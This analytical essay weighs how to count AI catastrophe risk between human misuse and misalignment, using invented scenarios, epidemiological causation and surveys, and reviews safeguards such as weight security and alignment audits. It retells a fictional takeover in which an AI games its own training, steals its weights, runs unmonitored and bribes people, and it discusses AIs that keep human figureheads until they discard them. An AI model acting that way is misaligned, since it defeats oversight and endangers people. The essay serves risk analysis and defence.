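Pessimists also worry about misuse. Barnett and Scher list it among four core risks, beside loss of control, war, and a lasting authoritarian regime or other harmful lock-in. They define it broadly, as malicious or incautious people using AI in ways that deliberately or accidentally lead to catastrophe. They rate both misuse and loss of control as high risks if governments continue to regulate AI lightly. If the US government instead took over development and raced to build superintelligence, they would expect a low risk of misuse. They would still expect a high risk of loss of control, since keeping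 terrorists away from a dangerous AI does not make it obey the government.

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares accepts that AI-enabled bioterrorism is a real issue. He objects to using it as a more respectable substitute for talking about superintelligence, because the two problems need quite different solutions, with only some overlap. In the man's case the overlap would have been large, since turning him away would have prevented both bioterrorism and the spread of an uncontrolled AI.

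### Human helpers in the book's takeover story

The story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the closest the pessimists come to describing a mixed case. SuperSummary's study guide to the book retells it in detail. A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable and runs it overnight on 200,000 chips to solve mathematical problems. Sable works out that Galvanic will later train it on its own successful reasoning, so it repeats certain thoughts while solving the problems, and the training builds those thoughts into every later copy. Once other companies are running these copies, the copies begin to coordinate, steal Sable's weights and set up an instance that nobody monitors.

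Sable then needs people. It befriends lonely individuals, runs social media personas through human proxies, gives criminal organizations sophisticated tools and keeps robots in a remote barn with an intermediary's help. To get into biology labs, it bribes researchers, funds questionable labs abroad and promotes lab software with built-in AI. Eventually a virus that Sable designed escapes from an institute in San Francisco. The police arrest a researcher who says he was trying to make a beneficial virus at his AI's suggestion. In the logs, his AI repeatedly warns him against it.

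Some of these people, including the criminals and the researchers who take bribes, know they are doing wrong, so the story is a mixed case by the definition used here. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, present it as an example of what a misaligned AI could do. The story also shows how an investigation could go wrong, because a detective who trusted the logs would conclude that a reckless scientist had ignored sensible advice from the AI.

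Sable's helpers fit the third step of the argument better than the general does. None of them commands an army or expects to rule. Sable tries several routes into the laboratories at once, so it can do without any researcher who turns down a bribe, whereas the general would have been hard to replace.

All of this happens before Sable becomes a superintelligence, about three years after it leaves the laboratory. Until then, it needs people to keep power stations and data centers running. Yudkowsky and Soares evidently think that nobody would control an AI of this intermediate kind either. However, they offer only the story's ending as a prediction and call the details illustrations. The story is good evidence of how they think about human helpers, but it doesn't provide any that real helpers would be as easy to find or replace as Sable's.

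### An ally who thinks he is in command

One way to test the second step is to keep the AI the same, change what the person wants, and see whether the outcome changes. Suppose the general's AI is a superintelligence with its own aims. If an honest defense minister who only wanted to protect the next election took the general's place and gave the AI the same supply lines and drones, the country would avoid the general's coup and be better governed for eight months, but the AI would still take over.

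The argument is strongest here. MIRI expects a hostile superintelligence to "make itself indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively", which fairly describes what the general's system did with his supply lines. His ambition determined who ruled in the meantime and limited who could inspect the AI. But if the system could outwit any inspector, experts invited by the minister would not have found much either.

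The pessimists accept that a person who really commanded a superintelligence could rule the world. Malo Bourgon of MIRI said on Clearer Thinking that someone who had one would probably have a decisive advantage over everybody else. But MIRI thinks nobody will really command one. If the general's AI did obey him, his coup would be misuse by the pessimists' own reasoning.

The test also separates harms within a single case. Anyone the general ordered killed on the night of the coup would have survived under the minister. Those deaths depended on what the general wanted, so the argument gives no reason to stop counting them as misuse.

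### An agent that does as it was told

The man's case is different if his agent is roughly as capable as a group of skilled humans and obeys him. If he told the same agent to run a bakery, there would be no epidemic. His wish therefore decides the outcome, contrary to the second step.

A pessimist can reply that the instruction matters less than it seems. People argued online that ChaosGPT was no more dangerous than the same program told to make cookies, because the danger comes from relentless pursuit of a goal and not from the goal itself. MIRI's reasoning is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and no rivals, and humans both use resources and might build a rival. This may be right for a superintelligence. It was true of the 2023 program only because neither version could have hurt anybody. Agents between these two levels could carry out a mass killing but are not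 so capable that baking would lead them to one, so whether they attempt it depends on the instruction.

Pessimists also reply that an AI that could be aimed at destruction would be an aligned AI, and they don't expect anyone to have one. If a superintelligence reliably killed people on its user's orders, someone must have solved inner alignment, and someone else could then aim a similar system at something good. MIRI therefore has little reason to plan for an obedient superintelligent weapon.

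This reply works better against the general than against the man. Ruling a country for 30 years requires an AI that keeps doing complicated things for the ruler's benefit. Killing everyone requires much less, and MIRI thinks most of the goals a superintelligence might have would be incompatible with human life. The man could therefore get his wish from an AI that ignored it. If cases are classified by whose wishes the outcome served, this one could count as both misuse and misalignment, because he wanted the outcome. Under the pessimists' fourth step, it would count as misalignment alone.

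The book's story also includes an AI constrained to follow orders. Sable builds this specialist in biomedicine to design the virus, and it is smarter than Sable within that field. The story is fiction, and Sable is better at building AI than people are. But if such a specialist is possible, a human might get hold of one too, and using it to make a plague would be plain misuse, even though nobody had solved alignment for superintelligence.

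Some definitions avoid the difficulty by counting the man's agent as misaligned even if it obeys him perfectly. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) associates one such definition with researchers whose main aim is to avoid an AI takeover. Under it, an AI is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world", which would include wiping out humanity. Barnett and Scher similarly define loss of control as AI disempowering humanity in pursuit of undesirable goals. By control they mean humanity's control over its future, not anyone's control over a particular system. The man's agent fits both this definition and their definition of misuse.

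A pessimist can use "misaligned" to mean only that an AI's goal is harmful, but the classification then no longer follows from the four steps. It would hold even if everyone could steer AI perfectly, because a perfectly steered AI can still pursue a terrible goal. To interpret a count of misalignment cases, readers need to know whether "misaligned" means that nobody intended the AI's goal or only that the goal was harmful.

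### AI that is dangerous but not superintelligent

The first step is about superintelligence, but a weaker system could do terrible damage while still obeying its user fairly well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that alignment comes in degrees, and that a very powerful, partly aligned AI might allow someone to cause a catastrophe through a single act of misuse. They call this the worst of both worlds, because partial alignment might do little to prevent the AI from taking over.

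They also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. An AI is statically aligned with someone if its goals match theirs now, and dynamically aligned if its goals keep matching theirs as theirs change. A dictator needs something close to dynamic alignment, because his enemies and plans will change over twenty years of rule. The man who wants the virus released needs his agent to keep one goal until the virus is out, and nothing it does afterward can undo the deaths. Imperfect control is therefore a much bigger obstacle for people who want to rule than for people who want to destroy.

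A common reply in online discussions is that the period of danger from such AI will be short, because hardly anyone wants to destroy civilization. Before someone who does gets an AI that can do it on command, somebody else will probably have a stronger AI that can do it unprompted. People who argue this way point out that perhaps a hundred actors have been able for decades to cause a global disaster with nuclear or biological weapons, and none has chosen to.

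That record is reassuring about a hundred governments and similar organizations, but much less so about everyone who can download a model. The total risk also depends on how long AI takes to go from around human level to superhuman. Barnett and Scher expect this to take less than a decade, and possibly much less. In the invented example above, 10,000 capable actors produced a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic release each year. A pessimist who ignores such releases would miss 1 percentage point of risk if the period lasts one year, and nearly 10 if it lasts ten. Nearly 10 percentage points is a lot to leave out, even for someone who thinks superintelligence will kill everyone afterwards.

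The period could be short if AI speeds up its own development. An article about Soares in The Tech (2026) describes how a sufficiently intelligent AI with access to the digital world could build better and better versions of itself. Soares observes that humans went from ten thousand people on the savannah to nuclear weapons, and that the savannah was a much harder place to start than the digital world.

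Pessimists can make a stronger form of this reply by conceding that misuse matters and denying only that it changes what to do about superintelligence. On this view, misuse becomes important if alignment is easy, but if alignment is hard, we would lose control of AI even if nobody misused it. This is right about superintelligence, so misuse is no excuse for neglecting alignment. Alexander makes the same complaint about critics who say the real danger is something other than superintelligent AI, such as people misusing AI. As he says, the danger could easily be both. But for the same reason, strong evidence that alignment is hard doesn't show that the man with the grudge is harmless in the meantime.

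### Deciding whether and when an AI gets loose

A person described as a trigger can still be important, because the catastrophe may not happen without them. Suppose a laboratory has built a dangerous AI and keeps it on an isolated computer while its staff look for a way to make it safe. An engineer smuggles it out. He had no influence over the AI's goals, so the second step is true of him. But if the staff would otherwise have destroyed the AI, there would have been no catastrophe without his decision.

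By the pessimists' own account, a release that merely happens sooner can matter nearly as much. MIRI mainly proposes delaying superintelligence for a long time so that researchers can learn to align it, and wants governments to prepare an "off switch", meaning the equipment, laws and institutions needed to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Someone who releases a dangerous AI in 2028 instead of 2040 takes away 12 years in which governments could have prepared the off switch.

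Barnett and Scher reason similarly about proliferation, the spread of dangerous AI abilities to more people. They worry that terrorists could misuse these abilities, and also that AI that can help with AI research would let more groups work at the frontier, making a coordinated pause harder. They therefore treat human wrongdoers as both a source of misuse and a cause of losing control.

The pessimists can answer that if one engineer hadn't released the AI, someone else would have. In their view, while several companies are racing to build superintelligence with methods that don't work, stopping one thief or fanatic delays disaster only briefly. MIRI also argues that cautious projects can't stop incautious ones by halting voluntarily. Assessing this answer requires estimating, for each kind of case, how often something else would have caused a similar disaster.

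The answer also depends on what governments do. It is most convincing when, as now, there are many developers and no agreement to stop. Under the worldwide halt that MIRI wants, lawful projects would no longer be about to cause the same disaster, and the few people able to break the ban might be the main remaining danger. Pessimists should then attribute a larger share of the remaining risk to human wrongdoers, even if they are no more optimistic about alignment.

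### Where the other side disagrees

Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought give human wrongdoers far more weight. Davidson considers AI-enabled coups about as important as AI takeover and much more neglected. In his account, both begin when humanity develops superhuman AI. In an AI takeover, the AI is misaligned, seeks power, and seizes it for itself. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group controls the AI, and it seizes power for them.

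The two accounts differ on the pessimists' first step, which is whether anybody controls the AI. Davidson only has to think there is a fair chance of building an AI that obeys a few people. That is enough for a coup, and it is a lower standard than an AI that is good for humanity, so he can hold this view without believing that alignment is easy. MIRI thinks the chance is tiny with present methods, so it expects a small group that seizes power to lose it almost immediately.

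Informed people still disagree widely on this question. The blogger at Bayesian Investor, replying to MIRI, is about 70 percent confident that researchers already have the basic ideas they need for alignment, and thinks much of the remaining work is sorting the good ideas from the bad and combining them. Anyone who agrees should expect many would-be dictators to get AI that works for them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung go further and argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier, because a method for making an AI follow its developer's wishes also works for a developer whose wishes are bad. If they are right, progress that proved MIRI wrong about the first step would increase the danger Davidson describes.

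Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with the pessimists' classification for another reason. They object to the fourth step, which classifies a catastrophe by what decided its outcome instead of by who started it. Three of their four sources of catastrophic risk are about what people and organizations do: malicious use, competitive races that push developers to deploy unsafe AI, and failures within organizations. The other is rogue AI. They put deliberate release under malicious use whether or not the releaser can steer the AI.

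Better evidence about alignment could therefore bring Davidson and MIRI closer together, for example if developers repeatedly managed, or failed, to give increasingly capable systems a goal that the systems kept when they had a real chance to abandon it. The same evidence would do little to change how Hendrycks and colleagues classify a deliberate release, because they could agree with Yudkowsky about everything that would happen after the man started his agent and still count the release as misuse.

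## Counting the risk: one set of scenarios under four rules

The choice of rule doubled misuse's share in the earlier 20-point example. A larger invented example separates the different kinds of mixed case, and can also show what preventing them is worth. Picture 100 equally likely futures. AI causes a catastrophe in 50 of them, so the total risk is 50 points, and each point is one future. The 50 divide as follows:

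- In 34, a misaligned AI takes over, and no human wanted it to.
- In 2, someone releases an agent with a destructive order, and the agent obeys.
- In 2, someone releases an agent with a destructive order, but the agent abandons the order and causes a catastrophe while pursuing something else.
- In 8, people ally with a misaligned AI to gain power, and the AI later discards them.
- In 4, people cause the catastrophe with an AI that obeys them throughout.

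The case of the man with the grudge belongs among the 2 futures with an obedient released agent, and the general's case belongs among the 8 with a discarded ally. The numbers only need to be plausible enough to show what each counting rule does, and are not a forecast.

### Misuse's share under each rule

A forecaster who assigns each catastrophe to whoever is in control at the end counts only the 4 futures with an obedient, controlled AI as misuse, or 8 percent of the risk. Assigning each catastrophe to whoever first chose harm or power raises the count to 16 futures, or 32 percent. Someone who can't choose between these rules might split the 12 release and alliance futures evenly between misuse and misalignment, which puts misuse at 20 percent.

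The remaining option is to count every necessary cause in full. Sixteen of the catastrophes needed a person who chose harm or power, so misuse gets 32 percent. Forty-four needed a misaligned AI, so misalignment gets 88 percent, and the two shares add up to 120 percent.

The table shows how many points each rule counts as misuse.

| Route to catastrophe | Total points | In control at the end | Chose harm or power first | Even split | Every necessary cause |
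|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover that no human wanted | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Released agent that obeys | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Released agent that abandons its order | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Alliance whose human side the AI discards | 8 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| People using obedient AI | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Misuse's share** | | **8%** | **32%** | **20%** | **32%** |
| **Misalignment's share** | | **92%** | **68%** | **80%** | **88%** |

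A ministry that divided a budget of $100 million in proportion to these shares would spend $8 million on misuse under one rule and $32 million under another, even though both rules use the same forecast. The gap between the lowest and highest figures is 24 percent of the risk, which is the share of the 12 release and alliance futures. A forecaster who thinks such cases are very rare would therefore get nearly the same answer from any of the rules.

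### Why the shares can add up to more than 100 percent

Shares can add up to 120 percent without any mistake, and epidemiologists are used to such totals. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces a disease, and call each condition in the set a component cause. Similarly, a light goes on only if the switch, the power supply, the wiring and the bulb all work, though people tend to name the switch as the cause because somebody flips it last.

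They illustrate the arithmetic with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. People who neither smoke nor drink get 1 case per 100,000 per year. The rate is 4 for people who only smoke, 3 for people who only drink and 12 for people who do both. If the people who do both had not smoked, their rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of their 12 cases, or 75 percent. If they had not drunk, their rate would have been 4, so drinking accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67 percent.

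These shares add up to 142 percent because cases that needed both smoking and alcohol count twice. On the simplest breakdown, 1 of the 12 cases would have happened without either, 3 needed smoking but not alcohol, 2 needed alcohol but not smoking, and 6 needed both.

In the AI example, 10 futures count as both misuse and misalignment: the 8 alliances and the 2 releases in which the agent abandons its order. The 2 futures in which a released agent obeys count only as misuse, because the agent has the goal its user gave it. If the forecaster's other column were loss of control instead of misalignment, these 2 would count there too, and the shares would add up to 124 percent.

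Ignoring the overlap leads to bad arguments. In the 1970s, scientists at the National Institutes of Health proposed that workplace exposures caused as much as 40 percent of cancer. Some critics replied by adding up the percentages for other causes, such as smoking, diet and alcohol, and noting that much less than 40 percent was left. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious because the critics assumed that every cancer has a single cause. Someone who argues that misuse can be at most 12 percent of AI risk because misalignment is 88 percent makes the same mistake.

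An even split removes the overlap, but the proportions are arbitrary. Rothman and Greenland describe a kind of fowl that develops yellow shanks (lower legs) only if it has certain genes and eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees yellow shanks in only one, and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer, who owns only that strain and feeds some of the birds white corn, concludes that the trait comes from diet. Each is right about what causes the difference on their own farm, but there is no reasonable way to say how much of the trait is due to genes.

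The same applies to the general. Suppose every army used a misaligned AI system that needed a human ally, but few generals wanted to rule. Observers would notice that coups happened wherever a general was ambitious, and would blame ambition. If instead ambitious generals were common and misaligned systems were rare, observers would blame the AI, even though the general's coup could have happened in exactly the same way in either world.

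A forecaster who needs figures that add up to 100 percent can list the joint cases as a separate category. In the example, 12 percent of the risk needs only a human wrongdoer, 68 percent needs only a misaligned AI, and 20 percent needs both. This is more informative than an even split because readers can still apply whichever rule they prefer.

Even so, it only summarizes what the forecaster believes about causes. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes researchers who use such shares to separate genetic from nongenetic causes of disease, or known causes from unknown ones, with no intervention in mind. A ministry considering a safeguard, however, needs to know how many futures the safeguard would save.

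### The replacement rate

If safeguards prevented every release and alliance catastrophe in the example, the total risk would fall by less than 12 points, because some of the 12 futures that avoided one would suffer a different AI catastrophe later. The replacement rate is the share of futures spared one kind of catastrophe that suffer another kind instead. If safeguards prevent m points of one kind and the replacement rate is r, the total risk falls by m(1 − r) points.

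Preventing all 12 points saves 1.2 points at a replacement rate of 90 percent and 6 points at 50 percent. These results don't depend on the counting rule, so a ministry that puts misuse at 8 percent of the risk and one that puts it at 32 percent should value the safeguards equally if they agree on the replacement rate. But if one estimates the rate at 90 percent and the other at 50, the second should value the safeguards five times as much, even if both classify the cases the same way.

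Even 1.2 points is a 1.2 percent chance of avoiding a global catastrophe, which would justify a lot of spending. But a ministry with a limited budget also has to compare that benefit with how far the same money could reduce the other 38 points.

Epidemiologists make a similar distinction. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) discusses people who acquire two complete sets of causes for a disease, so that removing one would not have kept them healthy. A case is "etiologic" if the exposure under study was necessary for the disease to occur when it did, and "excess" if the exposure was necessary for the disease to occur at all before the study ended. All 12 release and alliance catastrophes are etiologic cases, since they would not have happened how and when they did without the human wrongdoer, but only 1.2 of them are excess cases if the replacement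 rate is 90 percent.

A longer study period raises the replacement rate because other causes have more time to act. Suppose that after one AI catastrophe is averted, there is a 20 percent chance of another each year. The replacement rate is then 49 percent over three years and 89 percent over ten. Two forecasters who say "half" and "nine-tenths" may therefore agree about the danger and differ only in how far ahead they are looking. The rate also leaves out the benefit of the years gained before a second catastrophe, when people could make AI safer.

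The example provides a starting estimate of the replacement rate. Other AI catastrophes occur in 38 of the 88 futures that never had a release or alliance catastrophe, or 43 percent. If the 12 rescued futures were about as dangerous as these, the replacement rate would also be 43 percent and the safeguards would save 6.8 points. A forecaster who defends a rate of 90 percent has to think either that the rescued futures are much more dangerous than average or that the total risk is much higher than 50 points. Alignment pessimists think the total is much higher because they expect somebody else to build an AI that nobody can control.

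Futures with an alliance are probably more dangerous than average. Gatto and Campbell show that redundancy is more common when two sets of causes share a component. In their illustration, 40 percent of people have each component. If the two sets share none, 6.4 percent of exposed people complete both sets, but if they share one, 16 percent do. An alliance and an unaided AI takeover share a component because both require a powerful misaligned AI. If the general turns down a coup, the AI still has its aims and may recruit a colonel instead, or wait until it can take over without human help.

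Stopping the release of an obedient agent leaves no misaligned AI behind. Suppose the replacement rate is 90 percent for the 10 release and alliance futures with a misaligned AI, but 43 percent for the 2 with an obedient agent. Preventing all 10 would reduce the risk by 1 point, and preventing the other 2 would reduce it by 1.1. The man with the grudge would deserve slightly more attention than all the alliances and disobedient agents together, even though cases like his make up only 4 percent of the risk.

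Misalignment has a replacement rate too, because if researchers prevented all 34 unwanted takeovers, people could still cause catastrophes with AI in those futures. Catastrophes occur in 16 of the other 66 futures, or 24 percent. If the same rate applied to the 34, preventing the takeovers would lower the total risk by about 26 percentage points. The true rate could be higher, because an AI that reliably obeys is more useful to a dictator.

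All these figures assume that the safeguards stop every case of a given kind. But a company that refuses one person does not stop the next, who may use another company's model. The value of a single refusal therefore depends on how many other people are trying, whether they have other options, and how dangerous misaligned AI is.

### When the ruler is a figurehead

Replacement could also work in the opposite direction, with a human coup preventing an AI takeover. In April 2025, in the discussion under Forethought's post about its report on coups, one participant argued that this weakens the case for trying to prevent AI-enabled coups. Suppose that rule by a small group would be a tenth as bad as rule by a misaligned AI, and that a coup would end the race that creates most of the danger from AI. Extra coups would then reduce the total harm if more than a tenth of the futures they replaced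 would otherwise have ended in an AI takeover.

The argument assumes that coups replace AI takeovers and futures without a takeover in proportion to how common each is. Finnveden rejected this assumption because he thinks a coup leader keeps power mainly in futures where alignment has gone well, so a successful human takeover would mostly replace a future with no takeover.

Finnveden then described a case in which the AI systems are practically certain to come out on top eventually after the coup, but for now keep a human ruler because he is convenient for international politics. The ruler believes he is in charge. Finnveden asked whether this would be a human takeover or an AI takeover. The general was in this position for his eight months in office.

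For simplicity, assume that all 8 alliances in the 50-point example produce such a figurehead, and that the 4 catastrophes with obedient AI are all coups whose leaders keep power. If a figurehead's coup counts as an AI takeover, there are 4 human takeovers, and none leads to an AI takeover. If it counts as a human takeover, there are 12 human takeovers, and 8 of them (67 percent) lead to an AI takeover.

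So changing the definition triples the probability of a human takeover and raises the chance of a later AI takeover from zero to two in three. As Finnveden pointed out, the change makes no practical difference to how much coups reduce the chance that AI ends up in charge, because the AI removes the figurehead in the same 8 futures under either definition.

The danger is that somebody combines numbers from different definitions. "A tenth as bad" is a reasonable guess only for a takeover whose ruler stays in charge. If figureheads count as human rulers, 4 of the 12 human takeovers are a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, and the other 8 are fully as bad because they end in one. On average, a human takeover is then 0.7 times as bad as an AI takeover. A coup would be better than the futures it replaced only if more than 70 percent of them would have ended in an AI takeover, whereas the participant's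 threshold was 10 percent.

### Estimates that assume no AI takeover

Some estimates of the probability of human takeover assume that AI takeover doesn't happen. The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* gives the team's guesses for the probability that the chief executive of an AI company uses AI to become a dictator. They range from 2 to 20 percent, "conditional on avoiding AI takeover". A reader who wants the overall probability has to multiply them by the probability of avoiding AI takeover.

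| Chance of an AI takeover | Overall chance that a chief executive becomes dictator |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8% to 18% |
| 50% | 1% to 10% |
| 70% | 0.6% to 6% |
| 95% | 0.1% to 1% |

For a reader who thinks an AI takeover has a 70 percent chance, the 20 percent figure for dictatorship amounts to an overall chance of at most 6 percent. Comparing the 20 percent directly with the 70 percent would wrongly suggest that dictatorship is more than a quarter as likely as a takeover.

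The multiplication also assumes that someone more pessimistic about alignment would make the same guess, but they might not. The AI Futures Project thinks a takeover by a chief executive is less likely if alignment is so hard that only a slowdown coordinated by the government solves it, because officials would then be watching what happens inside the companies. Someone who expects alignment to be hard may think that most futures without an AI takeover involve such a slowdown. That person should lower the team's figure before multiplying.

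The condition also leaves out most human-AI alliances. In the scenario that accompanies the guesses, the chief executive of a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses an unmonitored copy of its AI to make the company's other systems secretly loyal to him, much as Nathan Reeves does in the earlier story. He eventually rules through the president, without needing a military coup.

This works only because the AI really is loyal to him. The AI Futures Project notes that if the AI were exploiting the chief executive and later turned on him, events would look almost the same from the outside. That would be an AI takeover, so the 2 to 20 percent estimate excludes it. In the 50-point example, the same condition would remove all 8 alliances from an estimate of coups, even though each began with people trying to seize power.

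The range also covers only a single chief executive. The team thinks the probability is higher if a small group counts, and writes in its scenario that a head of state could attempt something similar. An estimate of the risk from all human takeovers would have to add these cases without counting the same coup twice.

### How surveys word their categories

Surveys about the sources of AI risk also need a rule for mixed cases, which readers usually have to infer from the wording. The 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues, now mainly of historical interest, described misuse as "intentional misuse of AI by one or more actors" that causes an existential catastrophe. It had a separate category for war, which covered catastrophes whose immediate cause was deliberate human action, such as the use of AI-enabled or nuclear weapons. Another category, "Superintelligence", described a single AI with hostile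 goals that quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.

A worldwide version of the general's case would fit both misuse and "Superintelligence". If another country resisted and the AI fought it with the general's weapons, the case might also fit war. Clarke and colleagues later acknowledged that the survey had limitations, especially in how well it separated the scenarios.

The survey also defined an AI catastrophe broadly enough to include futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. These futures need not involve a wrongdoer or a hostile AI, so including them lowers the share of both misuse and AI takeover.

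Its estimate for misuse also depends on which average is used. The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five named scenarios and 20 percent for "other". These add up to between 70 and 82.5 percent, because medians need not add up to 100 even when every respondent's answers do. The means were between 15 and 18 percent for the named scenarios and 25 percent for "other". Misuse therefore gets about a tenth of the risk by the median and about a sixth by the mean, even with no cases reclassified.

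*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger exercise from late 2025, in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks. It ran for three rounds so that the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. They rated "dangerous capabilities" the most severe category and gave it a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practices continued. The category covers AI that can, for example, deceive people, design weapons or spread itself, whether the harm comes from malicious people, misaligned AI or some other failure. Much of the study's highest-rated risk therefore can't be divided between misuse and misalignment.

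Saeri and colleagues put harm that requires a person to wield AI as a weapon under "weapons and cyberattacks", and harm that could come from any of misuse, misalignment or accident under "dangerous capabilities". They add that the two categories overlap in practice. The case of the man with the grudge shows why, since he used the AI as a weapon but gave it only one instruction, and it did everything else itself.

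His case could also go under misalignment. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines misaligned AI as acting against "ethical standards or human goals, especially those of its designers or users". An agent that wipes out humanity on its user's orders acts against ethical standards and nearly everyone's goals, but not its user's. The general's coup fits misalignment too, and perhaps "power centralization", which covers AI-driven concentration of power within certain groups.

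These figures can't be added up to find misuse's share. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and those alone total at least 180 percent. This is partly because the categories overlap, and partly because a catastrophe in this study could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which, unlike human extinction, could happen several times in five years.

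A survey can avoid overlap by making respondents choose one cause, but this creates a different problem. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models, instead of people, to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and then to name the most likely primary cause. The options came from Hendrycks and colleagues, so "malicious use" explicitly included the deliberate spread of uncontrolled AI agents. Even so, 88 percent of answers named rogue AI, 10 percent competitive pressures, and 1 percent organizational failures. Malicious use rounded to 0 percent.

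The models may still have given malicious use some probability. If 241 forecasters all believed the 50-point example and each had to name the most likely source, all would choose AI takeover, because it accounts for 34 of the 50 points. The survey result would be 100 percent for rogue AI and zero for misuse, although misuse's share is between 8 and 32 percent. Kauk also warns that the models' answers are not independent judgments and probably reflect their training data.

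The wording also puts some human wrongdoing under organizational failure, where the examples include malicious actors stealing an AI. A theft followed by a release could therefore count under either heading. The question about probability, which Kauk took from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, avoids this difficulty because it names no cause. The researchers' median answer was 5 percent, but it doesn't show how much of that they would attribute to misuse.

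In a more useful survey, respondents would divide 100 points among routes to catastrophe as specific as the five in the example. For each route, they would then estimate how often another catastrophe would still occur if people blocked that route. Readers could apply any counting rule to the answers, and a ministry could work out how much a safeguard would reduce the overall risk.

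## Checking whether the count hides misuse: the safeguards at stake

Nobody has run a survey of that kind, but a ministry can check its own count with a simpler test. It lists the safeguards that would stop a mixed case and asks whether an official who had filed the case under misalignment would still pay for each one. If that official would not, and the official in charge of misuse has little money because misuse looks like a small problem, then nobody buys the safeguard. In that case, the count has hidden a risk that the ministry could have reduced.

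Suppose the ministry has a misalignment office that funds anything making AI less likely to acquire unintended goals or act on them. The ministry has classified the cases of the man with the grudge and the general as misalignment. If the office took its name literally, it would probably respond as follows.

| Safeguard | Mixed case it could prevent | Would the misalignment office pay? |
|---|---|---|
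| Protecting model weights from theft | Release of a stolen model | Yes, since an AI might steal its own weights |
| Training models to refuse | Release through a company's service | Perhaps, since companies teach refusals as part of alignment |
| Checking customers | Release through a company's service or on rented chips | Probably not |
| Keeping weights private | Release of a downloaded model | Only if the model might have dangerous aims of its own |
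| Penalties for releasing an agent | Release by someone who fears prison | No |
| Auditing models for hidden goals | Alliance with an AI that has its own aims | Yes |
| Limiting how much military AI one person commands | Alliance with a general | Probably not |
| Shared oversight of AI companies | Alliance with a chief executive | In part |

### Stopping a release

The man could get a model by opening an account with an AI company, by stealing one or by downloading one.

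If he opens an account, the company can train its model to refuse his instruction. Companies teach refusals in the same training that makes models helpful and honest, so the misalignment office may fund refusals without considering misuse. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that people get around refusals by exploiting conflicts between a model's training to be helpful and its training to be harmless. The company therefore also needs staff who find out who its customers are and what they are doing, and an office concerned with the goals of AI systems has little reason to pay for such staff.

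Companies that rent out computing power can check their customers too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think rules requiring this might reduce the risk of both misuse and AI takeover. How much the rules help depends largely on who gets checked. The misalignment office would worry about somebody training a superhuman AI, so it might check only customers who rent thousands of chips. That would miss someone running the best self-copying model in the experiments by Air and colleagues, which needs only one chip, at a dollar or two an hour.

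Protecting weights from theft passes the test more easily. A thief with the weights can do almost anything the developer can, including retraining the model for a new purpose. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that even the CIA, the NSA, Google and Microsoft have had severe security breaches. The misalignment office would fund protection because an AI trying to escape would have to copy the same files. But it might fund the wrong kind, such as software that watches only the AI and wouldn't detect an engineer who uses his own password to copy the weights out of sympathy for it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for US law, would require large developers to guard against insiders as well as outsiders and to test both defenses regularly.

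The label could do the most harm when a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Suppose the developer of a fairly small model asks the ministry for advice. The misalignment office tests the model, finds that it does what users ask and seems to have no aims of its own, and approves its release. The man downloads it the next morning. The model passed because it was obedient, but its obedience also makes it useful to him, and the developer can't recall the copies.

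Keeping weights private also has drawbacks. Published models let independent researchers with little money study AI safety. And if only a few people have access to powerful AI, they may be able to use it to seize power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are unsure how publishing the weights of powerful models would affect the two risks overall. The effect probably differs between models, because a small model is of little use for keeping a chief executive in check but may be all that a releaser needs.

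An office that thinks only about AI will also overlook the threat of prison. That threat won't deter a man who expects to die in his own epidemic. But in the Rogue Replication Timeline, most of the agents outside human control exist to make money, and the people who launch such agents usually want to be alive and free to spend it. Penalties for starting an agent that one can't stop, even if it hasn't hurt anybody yet, could discourage these people. The penalties might also discourage people who give an agent a terrible goal to entertain viewers.

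Other defenses work no matter who or what starts an attack, whether it's the man's agent, a misaligned AI or a terrorist with no AI. Anthropic wants governments to invest in surveillance systems, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure, so that biological and cyber attacks are harder to carry out and easier to recover from. These take years to build. But because both offices benefit, each may wait for the other to pay.

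### Stopping an alliance

The misalignment office would start with audits to guard against alliances. In its 2025 report, Forethought recommends "alignment audits", which investigate whether a model has hidden objectives. It wants auditors to have access to the model's internals and training data, and ideally also to the training code, the history of changes to that code, and other logs. Giving a model a secret loyalty may require unusual techniques, which are much easier to spot with these records.

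An office looking only for misalignment might overlook the records of code changes. If a model picked up its aims by accident, those records would contain no suspicious code, and auditors would have to find the aims in the model itself. But if a chief executive had planted a loyalty, the records might be the best evidence against him.

The same is true of several of the security measures that Forethought suggests. Developers can divide the work on a model among separate teams, have several people review all the code, and take a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, which is a short number that changes if anybody alters them. By storing the fingerprint in several safe places and checking it regularly, a company can show that nobody has tampered with the model. But this can't reveal aims that the model had before the company took the fingerprint, so it would protect the army against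 a saboteur but not against the system the general bought.

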